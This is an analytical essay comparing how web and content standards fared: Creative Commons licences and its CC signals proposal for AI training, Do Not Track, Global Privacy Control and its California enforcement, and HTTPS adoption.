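Most licensed works are photographs. In 2015, Creative Commons counted 391 million images, 47 million texts, 18 million videos and 4 million audio tracks across 16 platforms and one journal directory. Musicians and film-makers who make a living by selling copies have little reason to allow free copying, and none of the licences was designed to pay them.

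The NonCommercial condition causes the most confusion, because the licence defines it by the purpose of the use, not by who the user is. Great Minds, a non-profit American publisher that offers school mathematics materials under BY-NC-SA, sued FedEx for charging schools to photocopy them. In 2018 an appeals court ruled for FedEx, because the schools were using the materials non-commercially and FedEx was only making copies on their behalf. In Germany, a Cologne court decided in 2014 that "non-commercial" meant purely private use, which would have excluded the website of Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster. A higher court rejected that reading later the same year, but still found against Deutschlandradio because the broadcaster had cropped the photographer's name out of the picture. There is still no simple answer to whether a blog with a few adverts can use a NonCommercial photo.

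Nobody checks that someone who attaches a licence owns the work. If someone uploads a news agency's photo to Flickr and marks it BY, the licence is invalid, and a reuser who relied on it may be infringing the agency's copyright. Licences on AI-generated work can also be doubtful. Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, a presentation for Creative Commons, explains that a licence covers only the licensor's own contribution. If a picture has no human author in the legal sense, there may be nothing to license.

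Some licensors also make money from reusers' small mistakes. Under versions before 4.0, which was published in 2013, a licence ends as soon as the reuser breaks a condition, such as leaving out the link to the licence. Some photographers, and companies working for them, search the web for such mistakes and demand hundreds or thousands of dollars from people who thought the picture was free to use. Version 4.0 restores the licence if the reuser fixes the mistake within 30 days of discovering it, although the author can still claim for the period before the fix. Photos released under earlier versions keep their original terms. In 2021 Creative Commons published principles asking licensors to seek a correction first and not to make enforcement a business, but it cannot force them to comply.

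### CC signals and AI

In 2019 journalists reported that IBM had built a dataset for training facial recognition largely from licensed Flickr photos. Many of the photographers had not imagined this use when they chose a licence. Creative Commons responded that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance, as its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, recalls in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026).

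The licences do little to restrict AI training because they apply only where copyright would otherwise require permission. If a country's law allows developers to train on a work without asking, they can ignore the licence conditions. The courts have not settled when the law allows this. Among the rulings Hollich lists, one US court found that training was fair use (*Bartz v. Anthropic*) and another that it was not (*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*).

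On 25 June 2025 Creative Commons proposed CC signals, a way for the owners or keepers of large collections to state terms for AI use. They would first pick a type of use, such as AI training, from a vocabulary that the Internet Engineering Task Force was developing. They would then attach one of four signals in a form that software can read:

- Credit: the developer cites the collection.
- Credit and direct contribution: the developer also gives the keeper money or other help, in proportion to its means.
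- Credit and ecosystem contribution: the developer also supports the wider pool of shared works.
- Credit and open: the AI system must itself meet a published definition of openness.

Creative Commons acknowledged that this relied on AI developers taking part voluntarily. It hoped they would, partly because websites had long used a similar voluntary file, robots.txt, to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. It also argued that developers who ignored people's wishes would have less to train on, because people would stop sharing.

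Hundreds of people responded, many of them hostile. According to Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered*, critics thought the proposal legitimised AI training, wanted a way to opt out completely, and doubted that polite requests would work on companies that already ignored robots.txt. Creative Commons also conceded that the design did not suit individual artists. Downes (2025) wrote that signals let people "pretend there's some law against AI use of the content". Even Belshaw, a Creative Commons fellow, felt in *Is CC Signals the new robots.txt?* that the plan was out of touch with how large AI companies behave.

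Rick Anderson, a university librarian, raised a legal objection in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions about CC Signals* (2026). An author who has published under BY has already given everyone, including AI companies, an irrevocable right to reuse the work if they credit the author, so any signal added later is only a request. Anderson also asked how credit would work if a chatbot's answer drew on 5,000 BY-licensed books by different authors.

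By April 2026 Creative Commons had accepted the main criticism, writing that preferences without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It also decided against adding AI terms to its licences, which cover only copyright and related rights and do not let licensors restrict uses outside those rights. Its members disagreed too much to add such terms anyway, since some saw any control beyond copyright as a betrayal and others saw it as essential.

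The replacement is a standard contract. Organisations would use it when offering bulk access to their collections, for example as dataset downloads, according to Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (November 2026). Its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (May 2026) had proposed that heavy users could face more conditions and that public-interest uses would face none. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and the Munch Museum were among the organisations that met in Chicago in early November to discuss the contract. Some attendees were exploring early adoption, but nobody can use the contract yet. Creative Commons originally planned a first test version for November 2025 and now expects one in early 2027.

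The contract restores some of the features that made the licences spread. The 2025 signals would have required little from an owner, but any benefit depended on AI companies, which would have had to pay or give something up for nothing in return. With the contract, a museum can refuse a bulk download to a company that does not sign, so it could benefit even if no other museum took part. The contract would also be legally binding, and its standard text would spare small institutions the cost of drafting their own.

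But a contract binds only the parties to it, not a company that copies the same pictures from the museum's public web pages or gets them from someone else who holds them under a BY licence. The museum's bargaining power therefore depends on its download being much more convenient than scraping. The contract also requires a collection worth negotiating over and the technical means to control access to it, and the hobby photographer has neither.

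Individual authors still have only the existing licences to choose from. Some are moving to stricter ones, and the ACM, a large society of computer scientists that publishes journals, now recommends BY-NC-ND. Hollich warns that restrictive licences hinder human reusers while doing little to stop AI companies. In *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026), Creative Commons still officially advises authors to choose the most flexible licence that suits the work.

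## Do Not Track from 2009 and Global Privacy Control from 2020

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a short request not to track the visitor, whereas P3P had websites send their policies to the browser. The main browsers all had Do Not Track by the end of 2012, but very few websites acted on it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC), is technically almost identical, but California's regulators treat it as a legally binding request, and many more websites respond to it. Comparing the two is a good way to see what legal force adds to an opt-in standard.

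### One value in a request

When someone opens a news page, the browser sends requests to the news site and to the companies whose adverts, scripts or invisible images appear on the page. Each request includes headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name and the user's language. Do Not Track added the header "DNT: 1".

Do Not Track began in 2007, when ten consumer groups called for a national list like the one Americans use to refuse telemarketing calls. Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, explains that it would have named advertisers' domains so that browsers could block them. Nobody built the list, and in July 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm wrote a Firefox add-on that sent two headers, one refusing targeted adverts and one refusing tracking. Soghoian wanted both because many advertising companies that let people opt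 out of targeted adverts still collected data about them, but only the tracking header survived.

Stamm wrote the first version of the header in a few minutes, and Mozilla needed only 13 lines of code to add it to Firefox. But the header did not block anything. A site could ignore the request, send the same page and collect the same data, and the visitor could not easily tell. Users who turned the header on gained nothing unless companies chose to cooperate.

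### From the FTC's endorsement to the working group

The FTC endorsed the idea of Do Not Track in 2010. According to the digital-rights group EFF, people also proposed it then as an alternative to regulation. Firefox added the setting in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March and Safari in April. Chrome followed in November 2012.

In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group of advertising companies, publishers, browser makers and privacy advocates to write two documents, one defining the signal and the other defining what a site had to do when it received the signal. The group made much more progress on the first.

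Agreement looked possible in February 2012, when the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) promised at a White House event to start work on honouring browser signals. The DAA, which represents the main American advertising associations, expected to finish within nine months. The next month the FTC published five criteria for an acceptable system. The most demanding was that Do Not Track should go beyond stopping targeted adverts and also stop companies from collecting data on people's behaviour, except for purposes that fitted the context.

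The group argued for another year. In June 2013 its co-chair Peter Swire circulated a draft that he hoped could become a consensus text. The DAA and its allies responded with their own proposal. In mid-July Swire and the other co-chair, Matthias Schunter, rejected that proposal, giving their reasons in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). The DAA left the group that September.

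The remaining members published two proposed standards in 2015. EFF supported the technical one but opposed the other because it thought the loopholes would let companies claim to comply while still tracking people. The group closed in January 2019, citing a lack of deployment.

### What each side meant by tracking

Advocates and the FTC read Do Not Track as "do not collect", while the advertising industry mostly read it as "do not target". The two 2013 texts included this difference in their definitions.

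- Under the June draft, a company was tracking if it kept or used any record that it could link to a particular user, browser or device after the page had loaded. Outside companies that received the signal had to stop, apart from a list of permitted uses.
- Under the DAA's proposal, a company was tracking only if it kept or used the addresses that someone had visited on unrelated sites, linked to that person or device.

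Suppose a woman who has turned on Do Not Track reads several articles about off-road vehicles. Under the June draft, an advertising network on those pages could not use her visits to build a profile of her. Under the DAA's text, it could turn the visits into a score, delete the page addresses and keep the score. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the group an example in which the browser with ID 1234 had a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. The network could still show her adverts for off-road vehicles. The law firm Perkins Coie (2013) explained that stopping such adverts required the industry's separate, cookie-based opt-out.

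Privacy advocates, Apple and Mozilla all objected. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital-rights group, argued that the sensitive information was what people read, and that companies could still keep a precise description of each page after deleting its address. The DAA's own lawyer had presented a stronger framework that spring, which would have made ignoring the signal a breach of the DAA's code.

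Industry representatives told the group that they might need to keep detailed records for years to detect fraud, for about a year to prove that they had delivered adverts, and for up to seven years for auditors. Advocates doubted that a standard with such large exceptions would change much.

As a compromise, EFF, Mozilla and researchers at Stanford had proposed sorting users into groups of at least 1,024 and targeting adverts at each group. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up the unique identifiers their systems relied on.

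### Two accounts of the breakdown

Each side blamed the process. The DAA wrote in its withdrawal letter, which Pfeifle reported for the privacy association IAPP, that after more than two years of good-faith effort it no longer thought the group could produce a workable standard. The Network Advertising Initiative, an association of advertising networks, withdrew later. It complained in *It Is Time to Move On* that the group had shrunk from nearly 70 participants to barely a dozen, and that a few organisations with competing commercial interests would write any standard that resulted.

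The advocates were no happier. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had criticised the DAA's proposal, resigned in early August. He said the group had no credible timetable, no settled text and no clear rules for amending it. Swire, who had left for a job at the White House, replied to the DAA's letter that he no longer saw a path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

The procedural complaints were probably fair, since the group missed its deadline and changed chairs midway. But a better-run group would still have had to decide whether advertisers should give up data that earned them money, and advertisers had no obligation to accept its decision. A University of Oxford review of the episode called reliance on the tracking industry Do Not Track's weakest point. It also noted that many publishers depend on advertising, so an outright ban on tracking would have hurt them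 badly.

### The default in Internet Explorer 10

In May 2012 Microsoft decided to turn Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10. A month later the working group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft kept its default until April 2015.

Advertisers argued that a setting turned on by default did not reflect a user's choice. The DAA said companies would not follow "flags that are not set by consumers". Roy Fielding, who helped design the web's communication protocol, changed the widely used Apache web server so that it deleted the Do Not Track header from any request sent by Internet Explorer 10. A server cannot tell a default from a deliberate choice, so the change also deleted the header for people who wanted the setting on.

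Tracking was also on by default, and users had not chosen that either, which weakened the advertisers' argument. But turning Do Not Track on by default did raise the cost of honouring it. By April 2013 fewer than 2 million people, less than 1% of the US population, had used the industry's own opt-out. That July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a DAA member, told the working group that 20 to 25% of the users his members saw were sending Do Not Track, and that he expected about 50% before long. He said the industry had at first been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable".

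Many standards become more attractive as they spread, but each new user of Do Not Track made it more expensive for sites to honour. Suppose a hypothetical site has a million visits a month and earns an extra $2 per thousand visits from targeted adverts. If 1% of visits come with the signal, honouring it costs the site $20 a month. At 50%, it costs $1,000.

Turning on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer 10 fairly clearly helped put the signal in a large share of requests, but it also made companies less willing to obey it. Web hosts that made HTTPS the default did the work themselves, whereas Microsoft's default left the cost to advertisers and publishers, who could refuse.

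Microsoft's default probably sped up the collapse of Do Not Track more than it caused it. According to EFF, websites had not changed their behaviour when Firefox and Safari first offered the setting in 2011. Wiley said that browser add-ons, antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers were also inserting the header, and that many experts expected more than 50% of users to send it, and possibly more than 80%. In November 2018, more than three years after Microsoft dropped the default, the search company DuckDuckGo found that about 23% of American adults had Do Not Track turned on. This is a share of adults, so it is not strictly comparable with Zaneis's figure, but it suggests that many people would have sent the signal without Microsoft's help.

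### The sites that honoured it

Few websites are known to have honoured Do Not Track. Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest did at first. Twitter stopped in May 2017, saying that no industry standard had emerged, and Reddit also stopped. In 2020 Hoyt found that of the four, only Medium and Pinterest still acted on the signal. Google never supported it on its websites or in its analytics tools.

EFF tried to give companies a reason to comply. In 2015 it published its own strict definition of Do Not Track, backed by Medium, DuckDuckGo and others. Its browser extension, Privacy Badger, blocked companies that appeared to track users across sites, but unblocked any that promised to comply with the definition. One advertising company, Adzerk, announced its support that autumn, but Hoyt found that the scheme had not caught on with advertisers. Privacy Badger probably had too few users for advertisers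 to gain much by complying.

Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in early 2019 because trackers could use the setting to help identify the people who had turned it on. A tracker can recognise a browser without cookies by combining small details about it, including any unusual header it sends. Safari and Firefox now limit many trackers themselves, without needing the trackers' consent.

The US Congress did not pass bills that would have made the signal binding, including Senator Jay Rockefeller's in 2013 and Senator Josh Hawley's in 2019. A California law in force since 2014 requires sites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track but lets them ignore it. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) used a language model to read the privacy policies of companies that California's later privacy act covers. About 34% of the policies stated that the company did not honour Do Not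 Track, 2% stated that it did, and the rest did not specify.

### Global Privacy Control and California law

GPC began in 2020. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed it with newspapers such as The New York Times, browser makers such as Mozilla and Brave, and the EFF. With GPC on, the browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request and sets a value that scripts on the page can read.

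Unlike Do Not Track, GPC has a meaning set by statute. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 and amended in 2020, lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for cross-site targeted advertising. Covered businesses must treat GPC as such a request. The act covers companies that do business in California and either earn at least $25 million a year, trade the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or get half their revenue from selling or sharing such data.

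The law therefore settled what the W3C group could not, including who must comply and what they must stop doing. It requires less than the advocates wanted, because a site can still collect data for itself and pass it to suppliers whose contracts forbid them to use it for their own purposes. By November 2025 Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required businesses to honour GPC, and other states have similar rules.

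At first the legal duty had little visible effect. In February 2021 fewer than ten websites had adopted GPC. The California Attorney General later checked for companies ignoring the signal, and in August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that came out of those checks. The Attorney General alleged that Sephora had not told customers it was selling their data, had not acted on GPC and had not fixed the problems within the 30 days allowed.

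### The settlements from 2022 to 2026

The Attorney General and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforce the act. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) counted seven settlements by Attorney General Rob Bonta up to February 2026. It noted that the early cases were mainly about whether companies offered opt-outs at all, while the later ones were about whether the opt-outs worked. The main cases over ignored signals and other failed or missing opt-outs are below.

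| Date | Company | Sum | What the regulator objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Did not disclose data sales or act on GPC |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Shared data about health-related browsing after people had opted out |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied GPC only to the device that sent it, even for logged-in users |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million | Shared visitors' data with advertisers without notice or an opt-out |
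| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 | Some trackers ignored GPC |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Did not process opt-out signals and made opting out harder |

A larger penalty in May 2026, $12.75 million from General Motors, concerned data from connected cars, not the signal. Regulators have also acted without fines. IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* describes a joint sweep in September 2025, in which California and other states identified businesses refusing opt-out requests and told them to comply immediately.

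The orders often require more than a fine. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) lists what Hertz must do every quarter, including testing whether opt-outs work in different browsers and on different phones. When Hertz publishes figures on privacy requests, it must also report how many opt-outs came from signals. On the same day, CalPrivacy fined the clothing company Filson $217,987 and ordered it to stop selling device-based data to advertising companies until it could certify that it complied. The fine was low because Filson showed it could not afford to pay millions.

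*CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes how a single website visit can produce several privacy violations. Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, had trackers that connected a visitor's browser to one advertising company, whose code then sent personal information to others so that they could match their records. CalPrivacy counted these disclosures separately and found at least five violations per affected visit. In one test, clicking "Decline All" triggered a tracker from Meta. Minnesota investigated Polaris jointly with California and brought its first case under its own privacy law. Polaris settled with California without admitting liability.

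### Crawls that measure compliance

Researchers can test thousands of sites by visiting them with a browser that sends GPC. Many check each site's consent string, a short code that tells advertising partners what the visitor has chosen. In the older of the two main American formats, "1YNN" means that the site gave notice of the right to opt out and the visitor has not opted out. A site that responds correctly to GPC changes the string to "1YYN".

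Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, crawled 11,708 sites several times. About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had at least one of the four kinds of opt-out record the researchers looked for. Among those, the share that registered the opt-out in every record they used was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. That is about 15% of all sites that appeared to sell or share data, although some of the others may have honoured GPC in ways the crawler could not see.

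Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from California between August and November 2025. About 47% of the sites with the older string set it to opted out when they received GPC. An earlier study by the same researchers found about 50% in a different sample, so there is no sign of progress. For the newer string, which can cover several states at once, the share was also 47%, up from 15% in Hausladen's data for April 2024. Some of that rise may come from how Aziz and Wilson measured compliance, because they counted a site as compliant if any one section of the newer string was fully opted out.

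A correct string protects the visitor only if advertisers receive it. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertisers they saw on ordinary visits never received one. Even when they inserted correct opt-out strings on every page, half of the 20 largest advertisers they tracked received them in fewer than one request in ten. They also studied tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit. Depending on the opt-out method, only 5 to 7% of the sites with pixels stopped loading them, and 29 to 38% did not reduce them at all. Some of that tracking may be legal if the companies were working under restrictive contracts, which the researchers could not check.

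The harshest results come from webXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer. MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) reports that the firm tested 7,587 sites popular in California with and without GPC, and found that Google failed to honour the opt-out 87% of the time. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal, and that all three companies objected to the findings. The act does not forbid cookies as such, so a cookie may indicate a violation but does not prove one.

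CalMatters (2026) reports webXray's estimate that fines for every failing site could total billions of dollars. The six penalties in the table total about $11 million. webXray faulted about 4,200 sites, but regulators penalised only a handful of companies over opt-outs in 2026, so each site's yearly chance of a fine is around one in a thousand, though surely higher for household names. With fines of one to three million dollars, the expected penalty per site is a few thousand dollars a year.

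Even so, about half of the sites with consent strings respond to GPC, so complying must be easy for many of them. One reason is that many sites buy their cookie banners from companies such as OneTrust, whose software was on 18% of the sites that Aziz and Wilson crawled. Such software can typically detect GPC and opt the visitor out automatically.

### How much legal force added

In mid-2025, Dawoud and colleagues tested Do Not Track and GPC from California on the same 915 sites. They counted targeting cookies, which advertisers use to recognise people, and identified which came from outside companies. The table shows how much the number of third-party targeting cookies fell under each browser setting.

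| Browser setting | Sites the act covers | Sites it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | 8% | 23% |
| Global Privacy Control | 41% | 34% |
| Blocking third-party cookies | 1% | 20% |
| Ad blocker (uBlock Origin) | 87% | 93% |

On sites the act covers, GPC removed five times the share of these cookies that Do Not Track did. The gap between the two signals was 33 percentage points on those sites and 11 points on other sites, which suggests that the legal duty made a difference.

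The researchers also found that cookies of all kinds fell by 37% under Do Not Track, and concluded that websites still respect it. That conclusion is doubtful because blocking third-party cookies produced a fall of 33%, although only 4% of the cookies were third-party. The ordinary visits probably picked up extra cookies for some unrelated reason. The figures in the table may include the same noise, so the gaps between settings are more reliable than the individual numbers.

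Timing also complicates the comparison. The W3C had abandoned Do Not Track by 2025, so site owners had little reason to respond to it, although few sites had responded before it was abandoned either.

GPC had advantages over Do Not Track besides legal force. Its supporters did not need advertisers to agree on a definition, because the statute already had one. The duty to honor the signal applies only to larger businesses and only in some states, which lowers the cost of compliance. Cookie-banner companies had built software that could act on the signal, partly because European privacy law had created a market for it.

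Legal force has not made companies' declarations reliable. In Dawoud's sample, 29% of the covered companies' policies claimed to honour GPC. Among those whose sites set third-party targeting cookies both with and without the signal, 47% showed no reduction in these cookies when they received it.

GPC has also not yet faced the pressure that helped to end the talks on Do Not Track. So far it has mainly reached people who chose a browser that offers it or installed an extension. The California Opt Me Out Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require browsers operating in the state to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal, but not to turn it on by default. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on. Actual use will almost certainly be lower, but even the 23% that Do Not Track reached would put companies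 in about the same position as Zaneis's members in 2013, except that covered companies cannot lawfully ignore GPC.

Regulators are tightening the rules. Since January 2026, websites have had to confirm to visitors that they have honoured a GPC opt-out, but Grigsby (2026) found in *GPC Opt Out* that many cookie banners do this so confusingly that he wondered whether the confusion was deliberate. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed regulations that would name GPC explicitly and require businesses to act on the signal before loading any trackers used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

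## What the five histories show about why standards spread

Creative Commons is the only one of the five standards that came into everyday use well beyond its early enthusiasts. The table compares the conditions people and companies faced when deciding whether to adopt each one. It leaves out Global Privacy Control because California law requires many companies to honour it.

| | PGP | DNSSEC | P3P | Creative Commons | Do Not Track |
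|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Both correspondents, in effort | Registrars, hosts and domain owners | Websites | The author, in seconds of effort | Websites and advertisers, in lost income |
| Who benefits | Both correspondents | Mainly visitors | Visitors | The author and reusers | Visitors |
| Stand-alone benefit | None | Small, but larger since the 2026 certificate rule | Sites kept their cookies in Internet Explorer 6 | A wider audience and fewer requests | None |
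| Default | No encryption | No signature, at most registrars | No policy | All rights reserved | Off, except in Internet Explorer 10 until 2015 |
| Verification | Users check each other's keys | Some resolvers check signatures automatically | Almost none | Nobody checks who owns the work | Almost none |
| Enforcement | None | None against unsigned domains | Internet Explorer 6 blocked some cookies | Some research funders require a licence | None |
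| Latest share | About one internet user in 6,000 (2016) | 7% of domains (2025) | 13.6% of sites on ten lists (2006) | At most about 6% of Flickr photos (2016) | 23% of American adults sent it (2018), but few sites obeyed |

The standards cannot be ranked by the shares in the last row, because each has a different pool of possible users. A low share also does much less harm to a licence than to a standard like domain signing. A teacher who needs a picture of a bridge can pick a licensed one and ignore the rest, but few people would change banks because their bank's domain is unsigned.

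### What the cases share

In the four cases that stalled, whoever had to act first gained little or nothing until somebody else acted too. This is the only obstacle that all four share. With DNSSEC, P3P and Do Not Track, there was also a second obstacle, because companies had to do the work and visitors would have received most of the benefit. With PGP, the people who did the work were the ones who wanted the privacy, but they had hardly anybody to write to. Advertising networks took up P3P once Internet Explorer 6 gave them a reason of their own to do so.

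The default was against adoption in all five cases. Creative Commons spread even though copyright reserves all rights automatically and nobody checks that people who attach a Creative Commons licence own the work. So a standard can spread despite an unhelpful default and a lack of verification, at least if adopting it takes seconds and brings some benefit.

Other obstacles each affected only one standard. PGP was unusually hard to learn, a mistake with DNSSEC could take a domain offline, and the two sides in the Do Not Track talks never agreed on what tracking was. Unlike the other standards, Creative Commons could rely on copyright law that already existed in most countries, so a licence had legal force as soon as an author attached it.

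### The spread of HTTPS

HTTPS is a useful sixth case because it stalled for twenty years and then spread to most of the web. Netscape introduced it in 1994, and browsers supported it from early on, so a website could adopt it without waiting for anyone else. The main obstacle was the certificate, which proves to the browser that it has reached the right site.

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes what it took to get an HTTPS certificate before the free service of that name launched. The five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year. The site's owner had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, pay, wait for the certificate and install it, then do it all again when the certificate expired. Installation alone often took over an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

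Four pushes followed one another closely:

- **Search ranking.** In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS pages in its search results, though only as "a very lightweight signal".
- **A government order.** In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to move their websites to HTTPS.
- **Free, automatic certificates.** Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015. Software on the web server proves control of the domain, then fetches and renews the certificate without human help. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal.
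- **Browser warnings.** In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages. In July 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

The table below uses the share of pages that Firefox loaded over HTTPS. The 2014 figure comes from *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues), a study by Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The other figures come from Let's Encrypt (2016, 2017), *Looking Forward to 2019* (Aas, 2018), and two reviews (2019, 2025) by ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt.

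| Date | Page loads over HTTPS | Pushes since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Under 30% | |
| December 2015 | 39.5% | Search ranking, White House order |
| End of 2016 | About 49% | Let's Encrypt, HTTPS by default at large hosts |
| End of 2017 | 67% | Warnings on password and card pages |
| End of 2018 | 77% | "Not secure" label on every unencrypted page |
| 2019 | Over 80% | |
| 2025 | About 80% | |

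The share of pages that Firefox loaded over HTTPS had already risen by about ten points when Let's Encrypt opened, so free certificates cannot explain the start of the growth. The steepest rise, 18 points, came in 2017. By then Let's Encrypt had been running for a year, large hosts had switched their customers to HTTPS, and the password warnings had begun. When Chrome began labeling all unencrypted pages, the share was already above two-thirds, so the label cannot have caused most of the rise, although some site owners probably switched to HTTPS because they expected it.

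The order of events does not show how much each cause contributed. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list most of the same causes but do not say how much each one mattered. In a post quoted in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*, Let's Encrypt named ease of use first and pressure from browsers second, though it has an interest in the answer.

Page loads are also concentrated on a few large sites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), a study by Google and the University of California, San Diego, found that most visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. Felt and colleagues found that among 100 of the most popular sites not owned by Google, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. The companies running these sites could easily afford a certificate, and the researchers attributed the change to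 public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

Small sites had more to gain from free certificates than large ones. By 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other issuers combined, but it ranked fourth by connections from people using a test version of Firefox. Free certificates therefore probably did most to increase the number of sites with HTTPS, while decisions at large companies did more to raise the share of page loads that used HTTPS.

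Sponsors such as Mozilla, Cisco and the Electronic Frontier Foundation paid for Let's Encrypt's certificates. In 2020 Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites on a budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

The Firefox series undercounts HTTPS. When Mozilla measured again in early 2025 with better methods, 92% of page loads used it. Most of the rest went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where certificates are hard to get. HTTPS's share was 98% in Denmark but 55% in Myanmar and 51% in Sudan, even though free certificates and browser warnings reach those countries too.

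### Defaults and the power to refuse

Firefox allows a direct comparison between an opt-in setting and a default one. HTTPS-Only Mode tries to load every page over HTTPS and shows a warning if it can't. Users have to turn it on, and Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million ever have, a third of whom turned it off again. HTTPS-First Mode also tries HTTPS but falls back to an unencrypted connection without a warning if necessary. Mozilla turned it on by default in private windows and applied part of it to addresses entered in the address bar.

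In early 2025, HTTPS-First accounted for 30% of the page loads that Firefox upgraded to HTTPS, and HTTPS-Only for 2%. But about 14% of HTTPS-First's attempts failed, and Firefox fell back to an unencrypted connection. A browser can choose HTTPS for its users only where the website supports it.

WhatsApp's default encryption worked because the company controlled both ends of the conversation, whereas Internet Explorer 10's Do Not Track default failed because websites could ignore the signal. A company that can add a declaration by default may still be unable to ensure that it is true. Yahoo, for example, automatically attached its P3P policy to thousands of sites it hosted without knowing how their owners used data.

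### Penalties and checks

Internet Explorer 6 penalised sites for leaving out P3P tokens but not for sending false ones, which thousands did. Chrome penalises sites without HTTPS, and a site cannot avoid the penalty by falsely claiming to have it. The browser checks the certificate on every visit, and a trusted issuer must have confirmed that the applicant controls the domain.

This works partly because a certificate proves little more than that a site controls its domain name. Aas and colleagues note that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, use HTTPS. Software can check who controls a domain name, but it cannot check whether a shop deletes its customers' addresses as its P3P policy promised.

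Two US government mandates support the same conclusion. Federal law required machine-readable privacy policies, but about two-thirds of the government sites that Cranor and colleagues checked in 2006 lacked P3P, though their list included state sites that the law did not bind. The White House order on HTTPS raised its use among federal executive-branch domains from a clear minority to a clear majority in about a year and a half, according to 18F (2017), a government technology team. Anyone can test from outside whether a site uses HTTPS, and 18F published its data.

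Browser makers tightened their penalties only as HTTPS spread. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. In 2022 Chrome offered a setting that asks for permission before opening an unencrypted site. Google later turned it on for a small share of users, and the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

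In October 2026 the setting became the default for everyone. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explaining that the "Not secure" label was too weak because people often overlook it and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

In 2015 most page loads were still unencrypted, so Chrome's warning about unencrypted pages would have interrupted people far more often than it does now, even though Chrome does not repeat it for sites they visit regularly. Many might have learned to ignore it or changed browsers. Under the adoption rule, a penalty can start a standard spreading even when no one has adopted it. With HTTPS, milder pushes and cheaper certificates had to come first, because an early penalty would have annoyed the users of the company imposing it.

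Once nearly every site had adopted HTTPS, browsers could demand changes quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on a common type of issuer key, ECDSA P-256. Site owners have 102 days to replace them before visitors see a full-page warning. Few regulators could enforce a technical rule so fast. But browser makers choose which standards to enforce. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, never honoured Do Not Track on its own websites.

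### Two earlier studies of success and failure

Internet engineers have drawn similar conclusions from other cases. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, presents eight case studies. They include successes such as SSH and HTTP, the web's protocol, and failures such as WAP, an early system for bringing the web to mobile phones. The two most important factors in a protocol's success were that it met a real need and that early adopters benefited before the rest of the internet joined. Protocols succeeded most easily when the people who did the work also gained the most.

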